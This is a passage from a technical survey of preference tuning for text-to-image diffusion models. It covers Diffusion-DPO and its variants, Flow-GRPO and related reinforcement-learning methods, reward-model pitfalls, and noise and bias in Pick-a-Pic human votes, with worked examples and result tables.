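| Error on the loser | 0.2200 | 0.2203 | 0.2209 |

Before training, the two models are identical, so the bracket in the formula is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. In outcome A, the error on the winner has fallen by 0.0004 and the error on the loser has risen by 0.0003. The bracket is −0.0007, and multiplying it by −2000 gives 1.4. Since $\sigma(1.4) = 0.80$, the implied probability that the winner beats the loser is now 80%, and the loss is 0.22.

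In outcome B, the bracket is 0.0002 − 0.0009, which is again −0.0007, so the loss is also 0.22, although the tuned model has become worse at denoising both images.

A small $\beta$ lets the model drift further from the base before the pairs' effect on the weights fades. For a given $\beta$, a pair's effect is proportional to one minus the implied chance, a factor that has fallen from 0.50 to 0.20 in the example. With $\beta = 500$, the same errors would imply only a 59% chance, and the gap would have to be four times as wide to reach 80%.

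The exact value seems to matter little within a broad range. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried values from 500 to 4,000 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with *ToPO*, a weighted version of the loss, and the mean PickScore stayed between 21.40 and 21.54.

### The original experiment

Wallace and colleagues mainly tuned SDXL, using pairs from Pick-a-Pic, the public collection of votes used to train PickScore. Without ties, which make up about 12% of the votes, version 2 has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts. The images came from an early version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

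Salesforce's *Aligning Diffusion Models to Human Preferences*, the team's own account, describes a test in which five people compared an image from the tuned model with one from the original for each of 1,632 prompts from the PartiPrompts collection and 800 from the HPS benchmark. They chose which image they liked better overall, which was more appealing and which was closer to the prompt. Tuned SDXL won the majority vote in about two-thirds of the comparisons. If the votes were independent and every prompt equally hard, a single rater would have preferred the tuned model about 59% of the time.

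The team also compared SDXL, before and after tuning, with two closed systems of the day. Its win rate against Midjourney 5.1 rose from 42% to 51% on 346 prompts. Its win rate against Meta's Emu rose from 39% to 46% on 200 prompts, but with so few prompts each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so this rise could be chance. An early DPO version of SDXL Turbo, which needs one to four steps per image, won 55% of comparisons on PartiPrompts.

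### Training on the winners alone

A model tuned with Diffusion-DPO might win because it has learned from the comparisons, or just because it has trained on many attractive new images. Fine-tuning on the preferred images alone controls for the second explanation, since it uses the same winning images without the rejected ones. Xu and colleagues list scores for both methods on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts.

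| Base model | Training | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 20.54 | 0.07 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 20.95 | 0.25 |
| | Winners only | 21.18 | 0.64 |
| SDXL | None | 21.87 | 0.74 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 22.26 | 0.93 |
| | Winners only | 21.48 | 0.65 |

The control beats Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but does worse than the untouched base model on SDXL, probably because the images came from an early version of SDXL. They are better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's own output, so copying them helps that model, but the finished SDXL has little to gain from them. Diffusion-DPO can still improve SDXL because it learns from the difference between two images, even when both are worse than the model's current output.

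The control's lead over Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 holds across several tests. In the divergence paper, Li and colleagues compared the two using five automatic scores on three sets of prompts, and the control had the higher mean in all 15 cases. Their own method, DMPO, reverses the direction of the KL divergence that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises, so that the model concentrates on the most preferred images instead of covering everything people like. DMPO beat the control in 65% to 67% of comparisons scored by PickScore, but in only 48% to 51% of those scored by HPSv2. A claim that a method improves Stable Diffusion 1.5 by learning preferences therefore needs a comparison with this control, not just with the base model.

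### Likes and dislikes: Diffusion-KTO

Approval ratings do not come in pairs, so Diffusion-DPO cannot use them directly. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, introduced a loss that needs only a like or dislike for each image. They adapted it from KTO, a language-model method named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

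For a noisy version $x_t$ of a rated image, Diffusion-KTO maximises

$$\sigma\!\left(w\left[\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t)} - Q_{\text{ref}}\right]\right)$$

where $w$ is 1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one. The log ratio is again the tuned model's advantage over the base model in denoising. The reference point $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is an estimate of how far the model has moved in general, taken from unrelated images in the batch. A liked image pulls the model towards a larger advantage than this, and a disliked one towards a smaller advantage.

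The outer function also changes which examples most affect training. Under DPO's $-\log\sigma$, a pair that the model gets badly wrong still gets nearly the maximum weight in the gradient. The plain $\sigma$ flattens out in both directions, so an image far on the wrong side gets little weight, which limits the damage if the image is mislabeled.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a study with 100 prompts and 300 responses, people preferred Diffusion-KTO to the base model 75% of the time, to a model fine-tuned on the winners 72% of the time, and to the released Diffusion-DPO model 69% of the time. The last two figures are close, which suggests that people would have found the fine-tuned control and Diffusion-DPO about equally good.

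Li and colleagues derived the like and dislike labels in this experiment from Pick-a-Pic pairs instead of using real likes and dislikes. They counted an image as liked if it had won at least once, which gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. This rule labelled a poor image as liked if it beat a worse one, and a good image as disliked if it lost its only comparison. During training, they sampled liked images 80% of the time to make up for their smaller number. It is still unclear how well the method works with real approval ratings.

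The two images of a pair share a prompt, so the subject largely cancels out, but unpaired ratings lack this safeguard. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, point out that if the disliked images happen to contain many cats, the model may learn to avoid cats. Collecting both likes and dislikes for each prompt can reduce this risk.

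### DPO adapters in Stable Diffusion 3

In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) applied Diffusion-DPO to Stable Diffusion 3, a large flow-matching model. They added rank-128 adapters to all the linear layers of two base models, and trained the adapters for 4,000 steps on the model with 2 billion weights and 2,000 steps on the one with 8 billion.

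About three people voted on each comparison of images generated from 128 PartiPrompts captions. Voters preferred the tuned versions of both models, for general quality and for following the prompt. The tuned models' sample images also have better spelling.

On GenEval, the object-detector test, the larger model's overall score at 512 by 512 pixels rose from 0.68 to 0.71. Counting improved from 0.66 to 0.73 and colours from 0.74 to 0.83, but the score for placing objects correctly fell from 0.40 to 0.34. Esser and colleagues did not compare the adapters with full fine-tuning, other ranks or training on winners alone, so their test shows that a DPO adapter can improve a strong model, but not which part of the method was responsible.

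### One label for a whole picture

The most common objection to Diffusion-DPO is that raters judge only the finished image, but the loss applies their verdict to every denoising step and every part of the picture. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog", in which one image wins because its layout is right, although the cat's leg melts into the dog. Diffusion-DPO would reinforce the bad leg along with the good layout.

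SPO creates new pairs during training. It takes the next denoising step from one noisy image four times, with different random noise each time. A separate network, trained to judge noisy images, picks the best and worst results, and a DPO loss favours the best. Training then continues from one of the four results, chosen at random. Since both images in a pair come from the same noisy image, they share a layout and differ mainly in detail.

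Liang and colleagues trained adapters of rank 4 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and rank 64 on SDXL. The results for SDXL show a trade-off.

| Model | PickScore | Aesthetic score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 21.95 | 5.95 | 53.4% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.64 | 6.02 | 59.6% |
| SPO | 23.06 | 6.36 | 55.2% |

Ten people compared SPO with Diffusion-DPO on 300 prompts. They preferred SPO in 52.8% of cases and Diffusion-DPO in 27.1%; the rest were ties. SPO's pictures are prettier, but most of the improvement in following the prompt is lost, which makes sense for a method that compares details within a fixed layout. SPO took about 5% of the GPU time that Liang and colleagues report for Diffusion-DPO on SDXL.

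One drawback of SPO is that it brings back a reward model. That model is trained to judge noisy images using pairs of clean images with equal noise added to both, on the assumption that the better image stays better. This is a milder form of the assumption that Liang and colleagues criticise. They also state that SPO does not work on flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3, because those models' denoising steps are not random. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the step-by-step comparisons but uses the diffusion model itself as the reward model, which avoids decoding noisy images into pixels.

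ToPO works out how to weight the loss from the image pair alone. It adds the same noise to both images, runs the frozen base model on each, and measures where and at which noise levels the prediction errors differ most. The loss then gives those regions and noise levels more weight. The network's attention maps, which link words to regions, further raise the weight of regions relevant to the prompt. If two images of a robot differ in whether the "42" on its chest is legible, that patch should count for more than the background.

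In a blind study of SDXL with 16 participants and 300 prompts, participants preferred ToPO overall to Diffusion-DPO 63% of the time and to the base model 66% of the time. The small gap suggests that they saw little difference between Diffusion-DPO and plain SDXL. In the original experiment, Diffusion-DPO beat the base model two-thirds of the time, but the newer comparison between the two is indirect and the study allowed ties.

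Xu and colleagues also ran two controls on Stable Diffusion 1.5. PickScore was 21.24 with uniform weights, 21.38 with the proper weights shuffled to random places, and 21.54 with the full method. About half of the gain over uniform weights therefore remained when the weights were in the wrong places, though this estimate is rough because each figure comes from a single run. These runs also started from the model already fine-tuned on the winning images, which scores 21.18 by itself. Much of ToPO's lead over the released Diffusion-DPO model, which scores 20.95, comes from that starting point.

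### When both images become less likely

Outcome B in the worked example happens in real training. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, tracked the errors while tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The gap between winner and loser widened as intended, but the errors on both kept rising and the pictures got worse.

The model can get worse at denoising the winning image even as the loss falls, because the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the model's error on the two images. Often the easiest way to widen that difference is to make the model much worse at denoising the losing image, and the two images have enough in common that it gets worse at the winning one too. The same effect occurs in language models. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls it likelihood displacement, and proves that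 DPO makes an output more likely only if its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the current model.

Fu and colleagues limit the loser's influence. Let $L^w$ and $L^l$ be the tuned model's errors on the two images relative to the base model's, and let $\lambda$ be the weight on the loser. A small update of size $\eta$ changes the winner's error by about

$$\Delta L^w \approx -\eta\left(\|\nabla L^w\|^2 - \lambda\, \nabla L^w \cdot \nabla L^l\right)$$

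If the dot product of the winner's and loser's gradients is negative or zero, pushing the loser away does not raise the winner's error. If it is positive, the winner's error rises once the loser's weight $\lambda$ exceeds $\|\nabla L^w\|^2 / (\nabla L^w \cdot \nabla L^l)$. For example, if the winner's gradient has a squared length of 1 and the dot product is 2, the loser can have at most half its normal weight. Diffusion-SDPO recomputes this cap for every pair.

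Computing it exactly would require separate gradients for all the weights, so the method uses gradients with respect to the network's output and adds a safety margin. The guarantee is therefore approximate. Fu and colleagues report that their method gets better automatic scores than the methods it modifies, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and the newer Ovis-U1.

Both images can instead become more likely, with the winner gaining more. Wu, Huang and colleagues, in *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, found that the losers' probability rose throughout training with D3PO, a related method that generates its own pairs and ranks them with a reward model. They added a penalty that applies when the loser becomes more likely than under the base model. The penalty raised the aesthetic score from 7.28 to 7.80 on animal prompts and from 5.71 to 5.90 on Pick-a-Pic prompts. The same scorer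 provided the training signal, so these gains may partly be reward hacking.

### Old pairs and new models

A stored dataset becomes outdated as image generators change. The Pick-a-Pic images come from generators of 2023 or earlier. A newer model may no longer make the mistakes that decided those votes, and its own mistakes never appear in the data. Wu, Ruan and colleagues add that some pairs are of little use for training however recent they are, because two excellent images don't show what to avoid and two bad ones don't show what to imitate.

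Diffusion-DRO keeps a stored set of good images but generates new negative examples during training. One part of the loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the good images. The other part pushes the model away from the predictions of a recent copy of itself on newly generated images. Training updates that copy at intervals, so the negatives change along with the model. PickScore scored its images higher than those of earlier methods in more than 70% of comparisons.

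If the good images are worse than what the base model can generate, the fine-tuning part may make the model worse, as it did with SDXL. Online reinforcement learning avoids this because all its training images come from the current model.

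## Flow-GRPO: reinforcement learning on freshly generated images

Online reinforcement learning trains on images from the current model rather than stored pairs, so the feedback concerns mistakes the model still makes. Because raters cannot keep up with thousands of new images, the scores usually come from a reward model or another program.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., May 2025) brought this approach to flow-matching models. It also tested whether fresh images alone help, by running two versions of DPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Both versions used a group of generated images for each prompt and paired the highest-scoring image with the lowest. The offline version took all its images from the original base model, while the online version took them from a recent copy of the model in training, which was replaced every 40 steps. With PickScore as the reward, online DPO performed better.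 Both versions used the same update rule and scorer, so the difference must come from the fresh images. The gap might be wider against an old collection such as Pick-a-Pic, because the offline images in this test came from the same base model that was being tuned.

Flow-GRPO did better still than online DPO, and better than fine-tuning on the best image of each group.

### One update, step by step

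Reinforcement learning makes outcomes more likely if they were better than expected, so it needs an estimate of what to expect. Older methods train a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek devised for language models, generates several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average score instead. The result for image $i$ in a group is its advantage:

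$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose a prompt asks for four giraffes, and the model generates four images with 4, 3, 2 and 1 giraffes. Flow-GRPO's reward for counting is 1 minus the relative error in the count, so the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

| Giraffes | Score | Score minus mean (0.625) | Advantage (divided by 0.280) |
|---|---|---|---|
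| 4 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.125 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.375 | −1.34 |

The update makes the first two images more likely and the last two less likely, although the second image is also wrong. If all four images had the same number of giraffes, right or wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

To change an image's probability, the method works on the individual sampling steps. For each step, let $\rho$ be the probability that the updated model would make exactly that move, divided by the probability under the model that generated the image. The ratio starts at 1. Training maximises the average over all images and steps of

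$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

For the best giraffe picture, raising $\rho$ from 1 to 1.01 adds 0.0134 to the first part. Clipping removes further reward once $\rho$ leaves a narrow band around 1, which limits how much one batch of images can change the model. The second part is the KL penalty.

This update needs only the scores, so Flow-GRPO can use any program that returns a number as its reward, such as one that counts the giraffes in an image. DRaFT, by contrast, needs a differentiable reward.

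One weakness of Flow-GRPO is that it gives every sampling step the same advantage, although early steps settle the layout and late steps settle the detail. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers that followed Flow-GRPO, and many of them propose ways to assign credit more precisely. TreeGRPO, for example, generates several images from the same half-finished image, so any difference between their final scores must come from the steps after the branch. It trains 2.4 times as fast with similar results.

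### A sampler with randomness

Flow-matching models normally use a deterministic sampler, which suits GRPO badly. Each step has only one possible outcome, so there is no easily computed probability to put into $\rho$, and the images in a group can differ only through their starting noise. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the Euler step with a random one. For a step of size $h$ from $t$ to $t-h$, it is

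$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\right] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. Without the terms in $\sigma_t$, this is the ordinary Euler step.

The expression $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the current picture, because substituting $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ and $v = \epsilon - x_0$ leaves $\epsilon$. The sampler removes a little extra old noise to compensate for the new noise it adds. Liu and colleagues used $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ with $a = 0.7$. At $t = 0.5$ and with a step of 0.1, the correction lowers the strength of the old noise from 0.50 to 0.45, and the new noise has a strength of 0.22. The strengths of independent noises add as squares, so the total is again about 0.50, and the ordinary part of the step starts from the right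 noise level.

With small enough steps, the random sampler produces the same distribution of images as the deterministic one at every noise level. In Liu and colleagues' 40-step examples, the two samplers' images look equally good. Each random step is drawn from a Gaussian centred on the network's prediction, so its probability is easy to compute.

In the text-rendering runs, a noise scale of $a = 0.1$ gave too little variety within a group, and the reward rose slowly. Raising $a$ to 0.7 sped up learning, and 1.0 brought no further benefit. Much more noise ruined the images, so every image scored zero and training failed.

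Liu and colleagues also cut the number of sampling steps from 40 to 10 during training, and returned to 40 for testing. Images from the 10-step random sampler have shifted colours and blurred detail, but GRPO only compares images within a group, and all of them have the same defects. Training with 10 steps reached the same final reward more than four times as fast as training with 40. Using 5 steps did not reliably save more time.

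### The adapter and the KL penalty

Flow-GRPO trained only a rank-32 adapter with $\alpha = 64$, so the scaling factor $\alpha/r$ was 2. Each group had 24 images of 512 by 512 pixels, and training ran on 24 A800 GPUs.

The KL penalty compares the tuned model with the base model at every step, unlike the version in the DRaFT experiments, which covered only the last one. Both models' steps are Gaussians with the same spread, so the penalty reduces to a squared difference between their predicted velocities:

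$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t} + \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\right)^2 \lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

Its weight $\beta$ was 0.04 for the GenEval and text-rendering runs and 0.01 for the PickScore runs.

### Rewards that a program can check

Two of the three tasks have a right answer. For GenEval, the reward comes from the benchmark's object detector, with partial credit. For text rendering, the prompt asks for a sign with certain words on it. Text-recognition software transcribes the sign, and the reward is 1 minus the ratio of wrong characters to requested characters, with a minimum of 0.

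Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95%, above the 84% of GPT-4o, then a leading closed model. Object placement improved most, from 24% to 99%. Text accuracy went from 59% to 92%.

The detector and the text reader are neural networks, so a generator could learn to exploit their errors. Training and testing on GenEval also used the same detector and the same kind of prompt. Results on other material suggest that most of the gain is real. For 20 kinds of object that were absent from the training prompts, the score rose from 64% to 90%. The model had trained on counts of two to four, and its accuracy on five or six objects rose from 13% to 48%. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relations, the score for two-dimensional placement rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while the score for texture fell slightly.

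### A reward learned from people

The third task used PickScore as the reward, so it had no right answer to check against. Liu and colleagues ran all three tasks with and without the KL penalty and scored the results on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts outside the training tasks. The DeQA model rates images for visible damage such as distortion and broken texture. Higher is better in every column.

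| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the task, before and after | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
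| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

Without the penalty, the GenEval model generated the right objects, but its pictures became much worse. The reward came from an object detector, which doesn't measure how well a giraffe is drawn. With the penalty, the model reached the same GenEval score with almost no loss in quality.

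The PickScore run without the penalty had excellent quality scores, but its images converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. The table does not show this loss of variety because every measure in it scores one image at a time. Liu and colleagues show with sample images that the penalty prevented this collapse. They did not measure how much variety remained, which rater studies examined later.

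The penalty slows training, and reward hacking still occurred on some prompts. According to Liu and colleagues, stopping an unpenalised run early is not a substitute, because the penalised run eventually reaches the same high reward with better images. The experiment measures "human preference" with scores from reward models, several of which were trained on similar votes. A gain of 1.6 points on PickScore is therefore weaker evidence than a gain of 32 percentage points on GenEval, where anyone can count the objects.

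### Nearly equal scores, full-strength updates

Dividing by the spread of the scores is harmless when they differ for good reasons, but with a learned reward it can amplify errors. Reward models often give almost the same score to similar images generated from one prompt, and the division puts these tiny gaps on the same scale as large ones. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the result an "illusory advantage".

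Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, give an example with scores from CLIP.

| | Four scores | Spread | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear differences | 0.360, 0.370, 0.380, 0.390 | 0.0112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Near ties | 0.366, 0.367, 0.368, 0.369 | 0.0011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

These are also the advantages of the four giraffe pictures. A difference of 0.003 in a CLIP score, which may be meaningless, affects the weights as much as the difference between four giraffes and one.

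The share of an advantage that reflects true quality depends on how large the true differences within a group are compared with the reward model's errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.03 within a group, it accounts for 90% of the variance in the scores. If that standard deviation is 0.001, it accounts for only 1%. Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores makes the two groups' advantages the same size, although the second group's would otherwise be about a third as large as the first's.

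Purely random errors would still mostly cancel over thousands of groups. A small but consistent bias is more dangerous. If a reward model scores dark pictures slightly higher, and the images in a group are otherwise equally good, darkness determines the ranking, and every such group produces a full-strength update towards darker images.

Wang and colleagues saw this kind of drift when they trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO. With HPSv2 as the reward, the colours became badly oversaturated and the images collapsed around step 160, while the reward kept rising. With UnifiedReward, a newer model that also scores single images, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

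### Win rates instead of scores

Pref-GRPO addresses this by comparing images in pairs. For a group of eight images, a model called UnifiedReward-Think judges all 28 pairs, and each image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. The rest of Flow-GRPO stays the same, including the division by the spread of the group's rewards.

Win rates spread out between 0 and 1 instead of clustering, and Wang and colleagues argue that this is why they help. That can't be the whole explanation, because the next step divides by that spread. If a judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the advantages are again 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however similar the images are.

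Win rates reduce the influence of extreme scores. If four images score 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.390, the last has an advantage of 1.73 under the ordinary rule but only 1.34 with win rates. An image that scores far above the others because of a quirk in the reward model therefore has less influence on training. A model that sees two similar images side by side may also judge them more accurately than one that scores each alone.

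To separate these two effects, Wang and colleagues ran a control that converted the original UnifiedReward scores into win rates, which changed the form of the reward but not the judge. Their benchmark, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts and uses the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each image meets its prompt's requirements.

| Training reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
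|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO beats training on UnifiedReward scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench. Converting scores to win rates accounts for only 0.70 of those points, and the rest comes with the pairwise judge. The conversion seems to matter more for the drift in style, since it removed much of the dark look in the sample images by itself.

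The HPSv2 row also shows that a second preference score may not reveal when a model has got worse. The model followed prompts less well on both benchmarks and its colours were visibly wrong, yet its PickScore and aesthetic score rose.

Pref-GRPO still performs fairly well when its judge makes random errors. When Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. The test did not cover systematic bias, and a judge that consistently favours some style could still shift the model's images towards that style. The extra comparisons increased reward computation from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images per prompt, and from 5 to 22 seconds with sixteen.

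Another remedy, from Sun and colleagues, is to divide by the spread of the whole batch instead of each prompt's group, so near ties stay small next to clear differences. They also raise each deviation from the mean to a power above 1, which shrinks small deviations further. They compared this with DanceGRPO, a method closely related to Flow-GRPO and from the same month. On FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO lowered the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54, while the new rule raised it to 0.67. However, the counting score still fell from 0.74 to 0.64, and on long prompts the tuned model remained slightly below the base model.

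Experiments with language models support the diagnosis. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved both quality and variety when the reward was a learned Bradley–Terry model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free. Developers therefore have more reason to change the division when they train on a learned reward than when they train on a reward that a program can check.

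### Choosing prompts before generating images

Generating fresh images takes a lot of compute. For each prompt, Flow-GRPO generates 24 images in 10 steps each, which requires at least 240 runs of the network before any learning begins. This computation is wasted if all the images get the same score.

Filtering out such prompts afterwards saves little, because the images already exist by then. Hu, Mehra and Mussmann (2026), in *SPROUT*, describe a method of the same name that predicts from a prompt's text how useful it will be. Its measure of usefulness is the size of the gradient $g_i$ that a prompt's images produce, relative to the other prompts in the batch:

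$$u_i = \log \frac{\lVert g_i \rVert}{\text{median}_k \lVert g_k \rVert}$$

Training already computes these gradients. After each iteration, a linear regression learns to predict $u$ from CLIP's representation of the prompt and rates all 50,000 prompts in the pool, including those the model has never drawn. The program then goes through the pool in random order and accepts each prompt with a probability that rises with its predicted usefulness but never falls below 10%, so no prompt drops out.

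The test used a rank-64 adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a GenEval reward and 8 prompts of 24 images per iteration, or 19,200 images over 100 iterations. The training method was direct group preference optimization, which uses group advantages like Flow-GRPO but puts them into a loss on denoising errors like that of Diffusion-DPO. (DiffusionNFT is another online method that does without the random sampler.)

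With randomly chosen prompts, generating and scoring images took 56% of the training time. Averaged over three training runs, SPROUT matched random selection's final GenEval score in about 44% as many iterations (a 2.27-fold speed-up). Prediction made each iteration 5 to 7% longer, so a run of about 17 GPU-hours would shrink to roughly 8.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain, as it was 1.68, 2.55 and 1.17 in the three runs. After all 100 iterations, SPROUT scored 0.483 and random selection 0.470, with overlapping margins of error, while the base model scored 0.426. SPROUT's advantage over the course of training was statistically clear in this setting, but not with twice as many prompts per iteration or twice as many iterations. Gains were also uneven across skills. With SPROUT, the share of correct images rose from 0.39 to 0.58 for prompts naming two objects, compared with 0.51 for random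 selection, but fell from 0.37 to 0.34 for counting prompts.

SPROUT might work less well with a learned reward. When a program checks the images, a group with equal scores contributes almost no gradient, so gradient size is a sensible guide to which prompts are worth generating images for. A reward model rarely gives exactly equal scores, and dividing by the spread of the scores can make a near tie produce as large a gradient as a real difference. SPROUT might then favor prompts where the differences in score are mostly noise. The experiments did not cover this case.

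## What the Pick-a-Pic votes contain: rater noise and real disagreement

PickScore and Diffusion-DPO were both trained on Pick-a-Pic, where each preference is one click by one person. A click can be a mistake, or it can reflect a habit that most raters share or a taste that other people don't have. Tuning treats all three alike, but they affect the tuned model and any later test of it differently.

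### Who voted, and on what

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web app that showed users two images for a prompt they had written. The user picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user chose again, until they changed the prompt.

The users were volunteers who came through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit and logged in with a Gmail or Discord account. The team banned people who voted implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app at once. By the time of publication, 6,394 users had cast 968,965 votes on 66,798 prompts, an average of about 150 votes per user. More active users have more influence on the training data, but the 500 test pairs each came from a different user.

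People judged images for their own prompts, so they knew what they wanted, whereas a paid annotator would have to guess. But each pair has only one voter. The pairs also overlap, because a winning image stayed on the screen for the next pair. Unlike the images behind the Human Preference Score, the two images in a pair could come from different generators or use different guidance scales, so some votes may reflect a sampling setting more than the picture.

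### How often people agree

Each pair has only one voter, so the dataset cannot show how often two users would agree. Kirstain et al. instead asked friends and colleagues to guess the users' choices on the test pairs, and compared these guesses with the predictions of several automatic scorers. A guess earned one point if it matched the user's label, half a point if only one of the two was a tie, and nothing otherwise.

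| Who or what guessed | Points earned |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 56.8% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 56.8% |
| CLIP | 60.8% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% |
| Human Preference Score | 66.7% |
| Friends and colleagues | 68.0% |
| PickScore | 70.5% |

Chance is above 50% here because of how ties are scored. For example, if 13.6% of the labels are ties, a program that always answers "tie" scores 56.8%. The human guessers scored only 11 points above that.

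PickScore's lead over people at predicting users' choices could be due to chance, although Kirstain and colleagues call the result superhuman. With 500 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The people guessing saw only the prompt and the two images. A user who typed "a castle" while imagining a ruin at dusk may have had a good reason for a choice that looks odd to everyone else, so the guessers' low score doesn't mean that users voted carelessly.

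Other datasets collected judgments on prompts that the raters had not written. In the first Human Preference Score study, two participants agreed on 63.5% of pairs. For *ImageReward*, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained annotators, gave them criteria for judging images and collected about 137,000 comparisons. Training may make raters more consistent, but partly by teaching them the researchers' idea of a good image. According to *FestDPO* (2026), the HPS v2 data contain about 798,000 choices on 434,000 pairs, or about 1.8 per pair. That is too few to tell a pair on which 55% of people would agree from one on which 95% would.

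Researchers who test image generators with human raters have often not reported how much the raters agreed. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers in 2023 and found that none gave a figure for agreement. They proposed a standard protocol for human evaluation so that others could check and repeat a study.

### Mistakes and tastes can give the same agreement

Suppose that one image in every pair is truly better, and that each rater independently picks the wrong one with probability $e$. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

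$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

A 24% error rate would produce the 63.5% agreement in the Human Preference Score study, but so would error-free votes if, in every pair, 76% of people really preferred one image and 24% the other.

Showing the same pair to the same person twice would help separate random error from differences in taste. People would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other if all disagreement were random error, but would give the same answer both times if it were all taste. Without such repeats, an agreement figure gives only an upper limit on the amount of random error.

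Repeat votes would not reveal systematic bias, because a biased rater can be consistent. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from video. Current generators make clean slow-motion clips but often distort limbs when there is a lot of movement, so raters comparing two clips tend to choose the slower one. When the team tuned a model on such votes, they unintentionally made its videos move much less. They then generated both clips in each pair from noisy copies of the same real video, so that the clips would move alike and the vote would depend on other things.

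### Random error hides gains, and bias can create them

Let $p$ be the win rate that a tuned model would have if nobody made mistakes. With random error at rate $e$, the model wins a vote either by being better and getting a correct vote or by being worse and getting a wrong one:

$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

| True win rate | Observed with 10% error | With 20% error | With 30% error |
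|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 65% | 62% | 59% | 56% |
| 80% | 74% | 68% | 62% |

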